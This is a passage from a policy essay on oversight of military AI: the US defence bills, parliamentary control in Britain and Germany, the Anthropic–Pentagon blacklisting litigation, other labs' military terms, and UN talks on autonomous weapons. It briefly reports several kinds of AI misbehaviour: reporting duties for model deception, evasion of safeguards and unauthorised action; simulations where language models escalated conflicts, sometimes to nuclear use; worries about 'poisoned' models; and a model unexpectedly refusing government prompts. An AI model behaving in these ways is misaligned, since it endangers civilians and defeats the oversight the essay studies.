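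Staff began reconciling the two versions in September. As of 17 November, the chairs and ranking members of the two armed services committees planned to meet for the first time the following week, and a floor vote looked unlikely before December. In Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Holland & Knight expected a final act but reported that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign one. The briefing's list of major disputes covers budgets, Iran, shipyards and the department's name, but not AI. This could mean that negotiators broadly accept the AI provisions, or that few would fight to keep them.

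The spending bill could delay the authorisation bill further. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expected the two bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. If Congress has not enacted the authorisation bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the committees start again.

They would do so under new leaders, because Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They took at least 255 House seats and, counting allied independents, at least 55 in the Senate. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee and Smith the House one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The co-author of the AI text would then control the draft containing it. Coons may leave defence appropriations to lead the Foreign Relations Committee.

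The new majority can investigate more easily than it can legislate. With 55 senators, it would need five Republicans to end debate on a contested bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting, or 290 members in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. But even if no AI provision becomes law, a committee majority can call hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. Smith has promised more public testimony from senior officials, a revived subcommittee for oversight and investigations, and an examination of contracts with private companies.

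### What makes oversight work

Lawmakers need access to classified facts, and time and help to use them. Access alone was not enough before the vote on war with Iraq in October 2002, when members could read the full intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons in a secure room. *The Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. The records that the Senate committee's draft requires would be longer and more technical, and a member without an aide with a security clearance would have to read them alone.

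Congress has also had fewer technical staff of its own since it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office fills part of the gap, and its survey of ten Pentagon AI projects showed how much an auditor with access can learn. Other sections of the Senate draft would require the department to brief the committees regularly on how often staff use its internal AI platform, which models they choose and whether they use them for administration, analysis or planning. These briefings would show whether planners were relying on a model more than before, but not what the model had recommended.

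Independent testers are useful because they can contradict a programme office that wants its system approved. Yet Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the proposed budget of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. The Senate committee would give the same office new duties over AI. If Congress adopted both, the office would have to test fewer systems, test them less thoroughly or rely on data from the programmes it is supposed to check.

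Lawmakers can enforce their other demands by making funds conditional on a report. Field finds many such conditions in the Senate version, including limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives. But Congress has the most leverage when the department must request money every year. The administration wants $350 billion of its fiscal 2027 request through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. That sum includes $53.6 billion for drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

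The Pentagon argues that reconciliation gives it flexibility to make large one-time investments. Appropriators in both chambers have resisted, even though Republicans lead both committees. The House committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", and the Senate committee proposed moving almost $69 billion back into the yearly bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not bring the progress the committee wants. The committee's stated concern is steady funding, but yearly appropriations would also let it ask each year what the drones and computers are for.

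Contractors often know more about a model than the officials who bought it, so committees need to hear from them. The Senate draft would require large AI contractors to report security breaches and worrying model behaviour, such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised action. It would apply to those with defence AI contracts totalling at least $100 million, if they or the developer of their model had spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years. They would have 72 hours to notify the defence secretary of an acute risk, and the secretary would have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Gillibrand's bill would also make unauthorised autonomous action reportable (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

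Under both proposals the contractor reports to the department, so a company troubled by how the department was using its model would be reporting to the body it was worried about. Committees can question the company directly and can subpoena it if it refuses, but a firm that depends on defence contracts has reason to answer cautiously. If the executive required contractors to clear their replies first, lawmakers would receive the department's version from both the department and the company. Federal law forbids reprisals against defence contractors' employees who tell a member of Congress about violations of law connected with a contract, but it does not authorise them to disclose classified information to people without clearance.

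Secrecy also affects the legislature's own work. The Congressional Research Service records that the Senate committee considered its draft in closed session, so voters can read the AI provisions but cannot follow the full committee's debate on them. Closed sessions let members discuss classified programmes, but they also make it hard to tell who asked for a phrase such as "when appropriate given system design".

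### Britain and Germany

Britain's Parliament has examined AI in weapon systems closely but has few ways to make the government act. A special committee of the House of Lords spent most of 2023 on the subject and published *Proceed with Caution* that December. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a weapon's life and lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command. It also wanted Parliament to have enough information and time to scrutinise the policy, and warned ministers against using secrecy to avoid accountability.

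In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt an official definition and maintained that international humanitarian law already provided a sound framework for regulating such weapons. The exchange led to no statute on military AI. The committee could force ministers to explain themselves in public, which has some value, but it could not make them change the policy.

British law also does not require Parliament's consent to military action. Since the Iraq war, governments have often held a debate or vote beforehand, but this is a convention, and ministers ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 and Yemen in 2024 without a prior vote.

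Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of parliament, the Bundestag, before it deploys armed forces in operations abroad. A 2005 act requires the government's request to state the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, capabilities, duration and expected cost. The Bundestag may accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must withdraw the forces if the Bundestag then refuses consent. The Bundestag can also revoke its consent later.

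A German mandate therefore states a purpose that outsiders can compare with events, which neither Congress nor Parliament routinely receives. But the mandate covers the purpose of the mission, not of the systems used in it. The government's request for consent can list reconnaissance among the force's capabilities without mentioning that software ranks what the cameras find. The act also defines a deployment by whether soldiers are involved in armed operations. That definition may or may not cover drones that crews control from Germany, and it might not cover an AI system that supplies targets to an ally. The Bundestag could get some of the missing information by asking the government to name the decision-support systems a mission will use. It could enforce that request more easily than Parliament could enforce an equivalent one, because it could withhold consent until the government answered.

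### AI advice on whether to go to war

Most rules on military AI concern how forces fight after a government has decided to use force. Software can also inform that decision. It might estimate whether a neighbour's military exercise is cover for an invasion, predict how an enemy would respond to a strike or draft the options a president chooses from. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, who introduced a collection of research on the subject in 2024, distinguish such advice from automated self-defence, in which a system would start hostilities by itself. Advisory systems are closer to being used, and they leave the formal decision with an elected leader.

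Automation bias is one danger here. Another is that, because attacks are rare, most of a warning program's alarms may be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 large military exercises lead to an attack. A warning program catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980. It raises 116 alarms, of which only 18, about 16 per cent, are real. A minister who knew only that the program catches nine attacks in ten might take an alarm to mean that war is almost certain. In practice, no state has records of a thousand comparable exercises, and testers cannot stage invasions the way they can drive vehicles past the camp's vehicle detector, so they could not establish those error rates.

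Simulations are a weak substitute for evidence from real crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of eight invented countries and found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes abruptly and in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Newer models have since replaced all five, and the simulation involved no real voters, generals or deaths. The experiment is a reason to test the models that governments now use, but it doesn't show legislatures how those models would behave in a real crisis.

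Lawmakers see little of this advice. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The report must give the circumstances, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration, but not the analysis behind the decision. A German request for consent sets out the mission's legal basis and aims, and a British minister may publish a summary of the intelligence. In each case lawmakers receive a conclusion, and they need not be told whether an analyst or a language model first suggested that an attack was coming. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box" because people cannot fully see how the model reached its output, and secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing that officials used it.

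The Senate committee's draft would help only marginally. Its requirements bind the Department of Defense, and its record-keeping duty covers target selection and operators' actions. A president's staff could consult a model in the White House without creating any of those records. If they asked it whether to use a nuclear weapon, the bar on AI launch decisions would not apply as long as the president gave the order.

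A legislature could require more without making any intelligence public. It could oblige the government to tell a security-cleared committee whether AI contributed to the case for war, which claims relied on it, and what independent evidence supported those claims. Defenders of executive discretion would rightly object that this would slow the response to an attack in a real emergency. The objection is weaker when a government spends weeks preparing for a war of choice, because it has time to show the committee what the AI contributed before members vote.

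## The case for letting suppliers refuse some military uses

A company that trains a model usually learns where the model fails before any general or legislator does. Supporters of supplier restrictions argue that the company should therefore be free to keep its product out of some military work, and that the government should not punish it for refusing or for publicly explaining why. They can argue this without claiming that companies should decide how to fight wars.

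Two federal courts heard this argument in 2026 in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They ruled a month apart, one for the company and one for the government.

### From contract to blacklist

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its chief digital and AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

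Claude Gov's terms were looser than the commercial product's. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not treat either limit as a security risk until the dispute.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

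Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. He might instead declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Calling the company too dangerous to buy from is hard to reconcile with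 calling it essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any with Anthropic. After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close here" on a contract.

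### Why one designation fell and the other stood

Hegseth had made the designations under two procurement laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let the government exclude a supplier that endangers its systems, and Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either. Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court and filed both cases on 9 March.

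Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, and a company that states its terms openly and leaves the customer free to reject them is not acting covertly.

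The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, showed that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned". The department tests each version before use and decides when to install it, so Lin saw no urgency that could excuse acting without notice.

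She also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in his memo, Michael cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company's risk level had risen. The department had also skipped required steps. It did not discuss less intrusive measures, and its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the department's own regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one of the company's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to choose another supplier.

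The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under section 4713. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined in April to suspend that designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

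Section 4713 applies to "any person", not only an adversary, and its list of dangers includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, from the company's petition, that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

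Henderson argued in her dissent that this reading was far too broad. She said that Congress, in context, was targeting subversive or deceptive interference with government technology, not a company that openly enforces known restrictions on its own product. This summary of her dissent comes from RedState, a conservative outlet that welcomed the ruling.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
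| Court | District court, California | Court of appeals, D.C. Circuit |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also deliberate control of how a product works, whatever the motive |
| Skipped procedure | Serious | Harmless |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Struck down | Upheld |

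The statutes' different wording explains how an open, well-meant restriction could fall outside one and inside the other, but not why the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Both courts worked from the same facts and record, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin may have found retaliation easier to see because she was also reviewing Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which went well beyond what the department needed to replace a supplier.

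Henderson's argument about limits is stronger than the majority's. All software vendors decide how their products work, and many block some uses. Under the majority's reading, their main remaining protection is that the department must find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are unavailable. The majority accepted that finding on a record that Lin called "slim". At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao also stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so unpredictability would justify excluding either every supplier or none.

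For now both rulings apply. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the related orders. The Pentagon may still remove Claude from its own systems and keep it out of contractors' work for the department. But Mondaq advises contractors that they need to act only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The D.C. Circuit's decision does not bar other agencies from buying Claude.

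Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. In the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

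### Refusing in advance and refusing mid-operation

Anthropic's best argument is that it has watched Claude fail in training and testing, while a customer who sees only the finished model may not know which failures to look for. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing how it conducts operations. A supplier can set such limits without trying to command the military, as an aircraft maker does when it publishes a maximum load.

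The argument from reliability has limits, because the department can test a claim about reliability and the next model can make it out of date. If Claude passed demanding trials in the conditions where a weapon would operate, Anthropic would need another reason to refuse. The objection to surveillance rests less on reliability, since a model that tracked millions of Americans accurately might worry people more than one that made mistakes. In that case, Anthropic was making a political judgement that the law had fallen behind the technology. The company told the court as much when it described its limits as part of its "deeply held values".

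A supplier can still claim a seller's ordinary freedom to decline business. Even Thayer (2026), who defends the designation, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". He objects that a supplier on which missions depend creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

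The government's case is strongest on this uncertainty. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. With drones approaching the camp, the officer on duty could not wait for an executive to answer the phone. In civilian use, the commercial version of Claude had unexpectedly rejected some prompts in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

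The department also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had asked another contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Before the blacklisting, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. The government did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop it, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. Still, a commander might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would refuse to support a later operation.

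These worries are about being surprised by a refusal, which need not happen if the refusal is written into the contract before anyone relies on the model. The department can then buy another product for the forbidden task, or not use AI for it. It has a much stronger complaint against a supplier that interprets vague limits as events unfold. "Mass surveillance" is one such vague limit, because it is unclear whether searching one city's location records for a single suspect would count. Both sides would gain from settling such cases beforehand and dropping the telephone exception.

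Careful drafting will not settle who should make the final decision about a use that is lawful, valuable and possible with only one company's model. Katsas weighed the danger of a model shutting down during an operation against that of an unconstrained model identifying targets that do not exist, and concluded that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance. That conclusion rejects a company's claim to make the decision, but Katsas was applying a statute, which Congress could amend to balance the dangers differently.

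### What other laboratories accepted

Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They relied on the Pentagon's promise and did not change what the software could do. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If an analyst used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, the company would probably hear of it only from a contractor, a leak or the Pentagon itself.

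OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said publicly that its technology would not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions about people. The company said it would deploy its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve employees with security clearances.

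OpenAI's published contract wording is narrower than that list. It bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, the clause may exclude few weapons the department would otherwise approve. OpenAI later added a promise that the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Because of the word "intentionally", the promise would still allow what Amodei had warned about, a model gathering more than its user meant to collect.

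OpenAI's technical controls could matter more. A model that runs only in the cloud cannot steer a drone that has lost its radio link, and the company may be able to detect some forbidden requests. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because OpenAI published excerpts and explanations but not test results or the full contract. Neither the cloud rule nor the weapons clause would stop a cloud model from ranking targets for a crew that fires the weapon.

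OpenAI thus claimed more technical control over its military product than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. On the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, a safety system that blocks a lawful request could also count as manipulation. Trump's June memorandum adds to the difficulty by barring suppliers from making unapproved changes. A company may be able to keep its safety controls only as long as they never block something the department wants.

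Google and Meta have relied more on general policies. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The new version refers to human oversight and accepted principles of international law but does not list any prohibited weapons. In November 2024, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models, whose usage policy otherwise prohibits military applications. Anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta cannot monitor how an agency uses its copy or switch it off.

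None of these published terms gives an outside body the right to inspect military use. The department can check its own logs, and OpenAI may see some activity on its cloud service. Congress or its auditors could ask to see both, but the companies have not promised in their statements that anyone will share this information.

### Keeping models replaceable

A state could avoid much of this conflict by making sure no single model is indispensable. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that commercial models supply analysis while the state owns everything that governs how that analysis is used. They define "decision sovereignty" as control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, when versions change, what the system refuses, what it records, and who gives final approval.

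One worry is that a supplier can shape military decisions even if it means no harm. It might build its policies into what a model refuses, change the model's behaviour with an update, or gain bargaining power because the customer fears losing access. The customer may also be unable to work out why the model withheld an answer. Over time, staff may come to assume that they should ask only for what the model will do.

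In Wei and Shu's design, incoming data is first labelled with its source and uncertainty. One or more models then produce analysis in a common format. Software owned by the state chooses between the models, applies its own limits and sends difficult cases to a more senior person. A person must approve every consequential action, and a log records the model, version, prompt, rules and final action. Because every model's output has the same format, the state can replace one model without rebuilding the rest of the system. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws or fails certification.

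Wei and Shu argue for a design but do not report building or testing such a system. Wei works at a Chinese university's college of plant protection, and Shu works at an institute named after the framework the paper promotes. Much of their advice is still sound. Buyers of ordinary software often insist on keeping an old version until they have tested the new one, and buyers have more reason to do so when the software ranks targets.

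Connecting a new model is easier than showing that it does the same job. Suppose the camp's first model catches nine of ten attackers' vehicles. A second model accepts the same video and returns a list in the same format but catches only six, so three more get through even though the software around it works correctly. The state would have to test the replacement, adjust its settings and retrain the guards before relying on it. Another weakness of the state's own layer is that, although it can block a model's answer, it cannot make a model answer when it refuses.

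The Anthropic dispute gives some idea of how disruptive it is to replace a supplier's model. According to an earlier law-firm alert on Mondaq, contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude, rebuild internal tools around other models and remove it from proposal writing, coding and document review. Hegseth gave the Pentagon itself six months to switch. The affected tasks were largely office work, where a worse replacement wastes time, but a similar change in targeting software could lead to deaths.

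Replacement is also hard when one supplier is ahead. In April, weeks after the blacklisting, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. Even a state that designs its systems to work with many suppliers may still want the one model that finds flaws the others miss.

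Open-weight models, which a buyer can download and run, would reduce the danger of a supplier's withdrawal because the state could keep a tested copy indefinitely. But the state would have to maintain and secure the model itself, and might fall behind an adversary that used newer ones. A sensible compromise would be to keep an older, fully tested model ready for essential tasks and use a commercial one for the rest.

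### A safeguard or a substitute for one

If the state can easily replace one supplier's model with another's, a supplier's refusal endangers operations less but also protects the public less. Hegseth told Amodei that he had other vendors. If one company refuses to support mass surveillance and another agrees, the programme may still go ahead without the first company's product. Refusal would stop it only if every capable supplier refused, or if the remaining models were too poor for the work. Companies could not easily organise a joint refusal without raising antitrust questions, and voters might not want a few firms to hold that power.

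Companies can also give up their limits without anyone else's consent. Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions on the Pentagon in negotiations in autumn 2025, and voters had no say in which two it kept. Its board could drop those as well under pressure from investors or from a government threatening the company's other business. A statute would cover every supplier's model, and an inspector could enforce it.

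Supplier restrictions therefore lack most of what makes a safeguard democratic, namely legal authority and a check by someone who answers to the public. But Anthropic's refusal revealed what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, which elections and closed committee sessions had not, and the lawsuit put the emails, the risk memo and the contract terms on the public record. Voters now know more about this negotiation than about the review of any autonomous weapon. Members of Congress took up the same two subjects in their bills.

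Anthropic had a commercial interest in its position, since a reputation for restraint can attract customers and staff. But it also took a risk. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The government replied that the company had kept growing, but by then Lin had suspended most of the measures.

Other firms may conclude that refusing is too risky. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the blacklisting would discourage professional debate. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The majority did accept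 that the company's advocacy is protected speech. A supplier may therefore criticise the department freely, but if it rejects a contract term, it risks exclusion from all of the department's work, including work done by other contractors.

Congress could preserve the useful role suppliers play without giving them the power that critics fear. It could decide for itself whether to forbid domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and give auditors access to the logs that would show a breach. It could require suppliers to disclose known failures before a sale. It could also amend section 4713 so that a restriction the supplier disclosed in advance does not by itself make the supplier a security risk, while the department could still buy elsewhere.

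## The case for binding international rules

An act of Congress would bind the Pentagon but not the Russian or Chinese armed forces. Supporters of international rules think national limits on military AI will fail for this reason. A government may fear losing a war if it keeps a person in charge of every strike and its enemy does not. Supporters therefore argue that rivals will keep to a limit only if a treaty commits all of them at once.

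Suppose two armies each fly a hundred drones, and jamming cuts the radio links to half of each fleet. If both armies require an operator's approval for each strike, each has fifty usable drones. If one army lets its drones choose their own targets, it has a hundred against fifty. The other army then does the same and the sides are equal again, but nobody is approving strikes. Both might have preferred to stay at fifty, but neither could rely on the other to do so. The Senate committee's heavily qualified duty to supervise weapons already allows for this pressure.

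### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a formal role under the Geneva Conventions, wants a two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), states should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, states should restrict the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

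Under the proposed rules, a gun at the guarded camp that picked out people on foot and fired without approval would be illegal, however accurate it was. A gun that shot down incoming drones could be legal if it covered only the camp's perimeter and the guards switched it on only during an attack. Directive 3000.09 is more permissive because it allows senior American officials to approve an autonomous weapon that targets people.

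The Russian drone that reportedly selected a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as its target would probably belong in the restricted tier, since it attacked an object. The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that such weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. That rule would exclude a petrol station as an intended target, but it could not prevent software from mistaking the station for a military object.

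The ICRC cites as a precedent a 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. The precedent is encouraging, but armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas autonomy keeps a drone working after jamming has cut its radio link. The ICRC also describes autonomous weapons as already "spreading fast", so the chance to act early may be passing. Activists see a little more time. They believe armed forces have used drones that strike independently only in select instances, according to an Associated Press report, Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

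### The Geneva conference

The blinding-laser protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so one state can block a new rule.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts spent thirty days in formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the result would be binding. The group agreed its text on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text a week later at a preparatory meeting. The only record of that meeting cited here is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text characterises lethal autonomous weapons and affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them. It requires the control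 and human judgement needed to comply with that law, and covers risk reduction and accountability.

Reaching agreement meant leaving out provisions that some states wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes and the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgement in practice. France wanted more work on legal reviews of modified systems and on limiting a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Those omissions matter because an update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it.

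The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres also asked for one, with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". About a hundred states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters).

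LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that backed a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine's position is some evidence that a country fighting for survival can consider limits on autonomous weapons, although being open to a protocol doesn't commit it to anything.

On 21 November, the conference agreed a two-year mandate for experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the conference's president, Julien Thöni, as saying that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Anews reports that the experts will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument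 was "still open; it's not closed", although the states that refused to negotiate in November can refuse again in 2028.

The mandate still goes further than the one from the previous review conference, in December 2021, which gave the experts ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and possible measures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The experts now have an agreed text and instructions to turn it into an instrument. However, Austria had warned in September that only a commitment to a concrete outcome could settle the remaining disputes, and that more deliberation would not.

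The UN General Assembly votes on resolutions and does not need consensus. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with 163 states in favour. The committee's vote a year earlier was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. In 2023 the vote was 164 to 5, again with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

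Support for these resolutions has hardly grown in three years, but states are now voting for resolutions that ask for more. The 2023 resolution requested a report on governments' views, while the ICRC reads the latest one as a call to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions do not bind states, and voting for "an instrument" is a weaker commitment than supporting a treaty. This explains how 163 states could back the resolution when only about a hundred supported binding rules in Geneva.

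### Commitments without legal force

Governments have also made voluntary commitments, which cover more kinds of military AI. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024. They agreed to define the uses of military AI clearly, test systems throughout their life cycles, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications and train staff to resist automation bias. The declaration applies to military AI in general, including programs that rank targets. But no outside body checks whether states comply, and a government can abandon the commitments without breaking any law.

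The REAIM summits began in The Hague in February 2023 and continued in Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026. About sixty states supported the outcome of each of the first two. China endorsed the Hague text but not the Seoul one. Only 35 states signed the A Coruña declaration, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

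At A Coruña, the United States would not sign 20 non-binding principles, though it had launched a declaration of its own only three years earlier. Its refusal weakens the case for voluntary rules, whose defenders argue that major powers will accept commitments they can interpret for themselves more readily than a treaty. If the main obstacle is a government's view of military AI, softening the commitments may not persuade it to rejoin.

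### Why a recommendation tool falls outside

The negotiations in Geneva concern weapons that select and attack targets. The experts' draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

A gun at the camp that automatically fires at the top-ranked vehicle would fit that description. On a plain reading, the separate program that ranks vehicles for an officer would not, because a person has to act before anyone fires. The experts revised the draft before September, but the American delegation praised the final characterisation for showing how autonomous weapons differ from other weapons, which suggests that the focus did not change.

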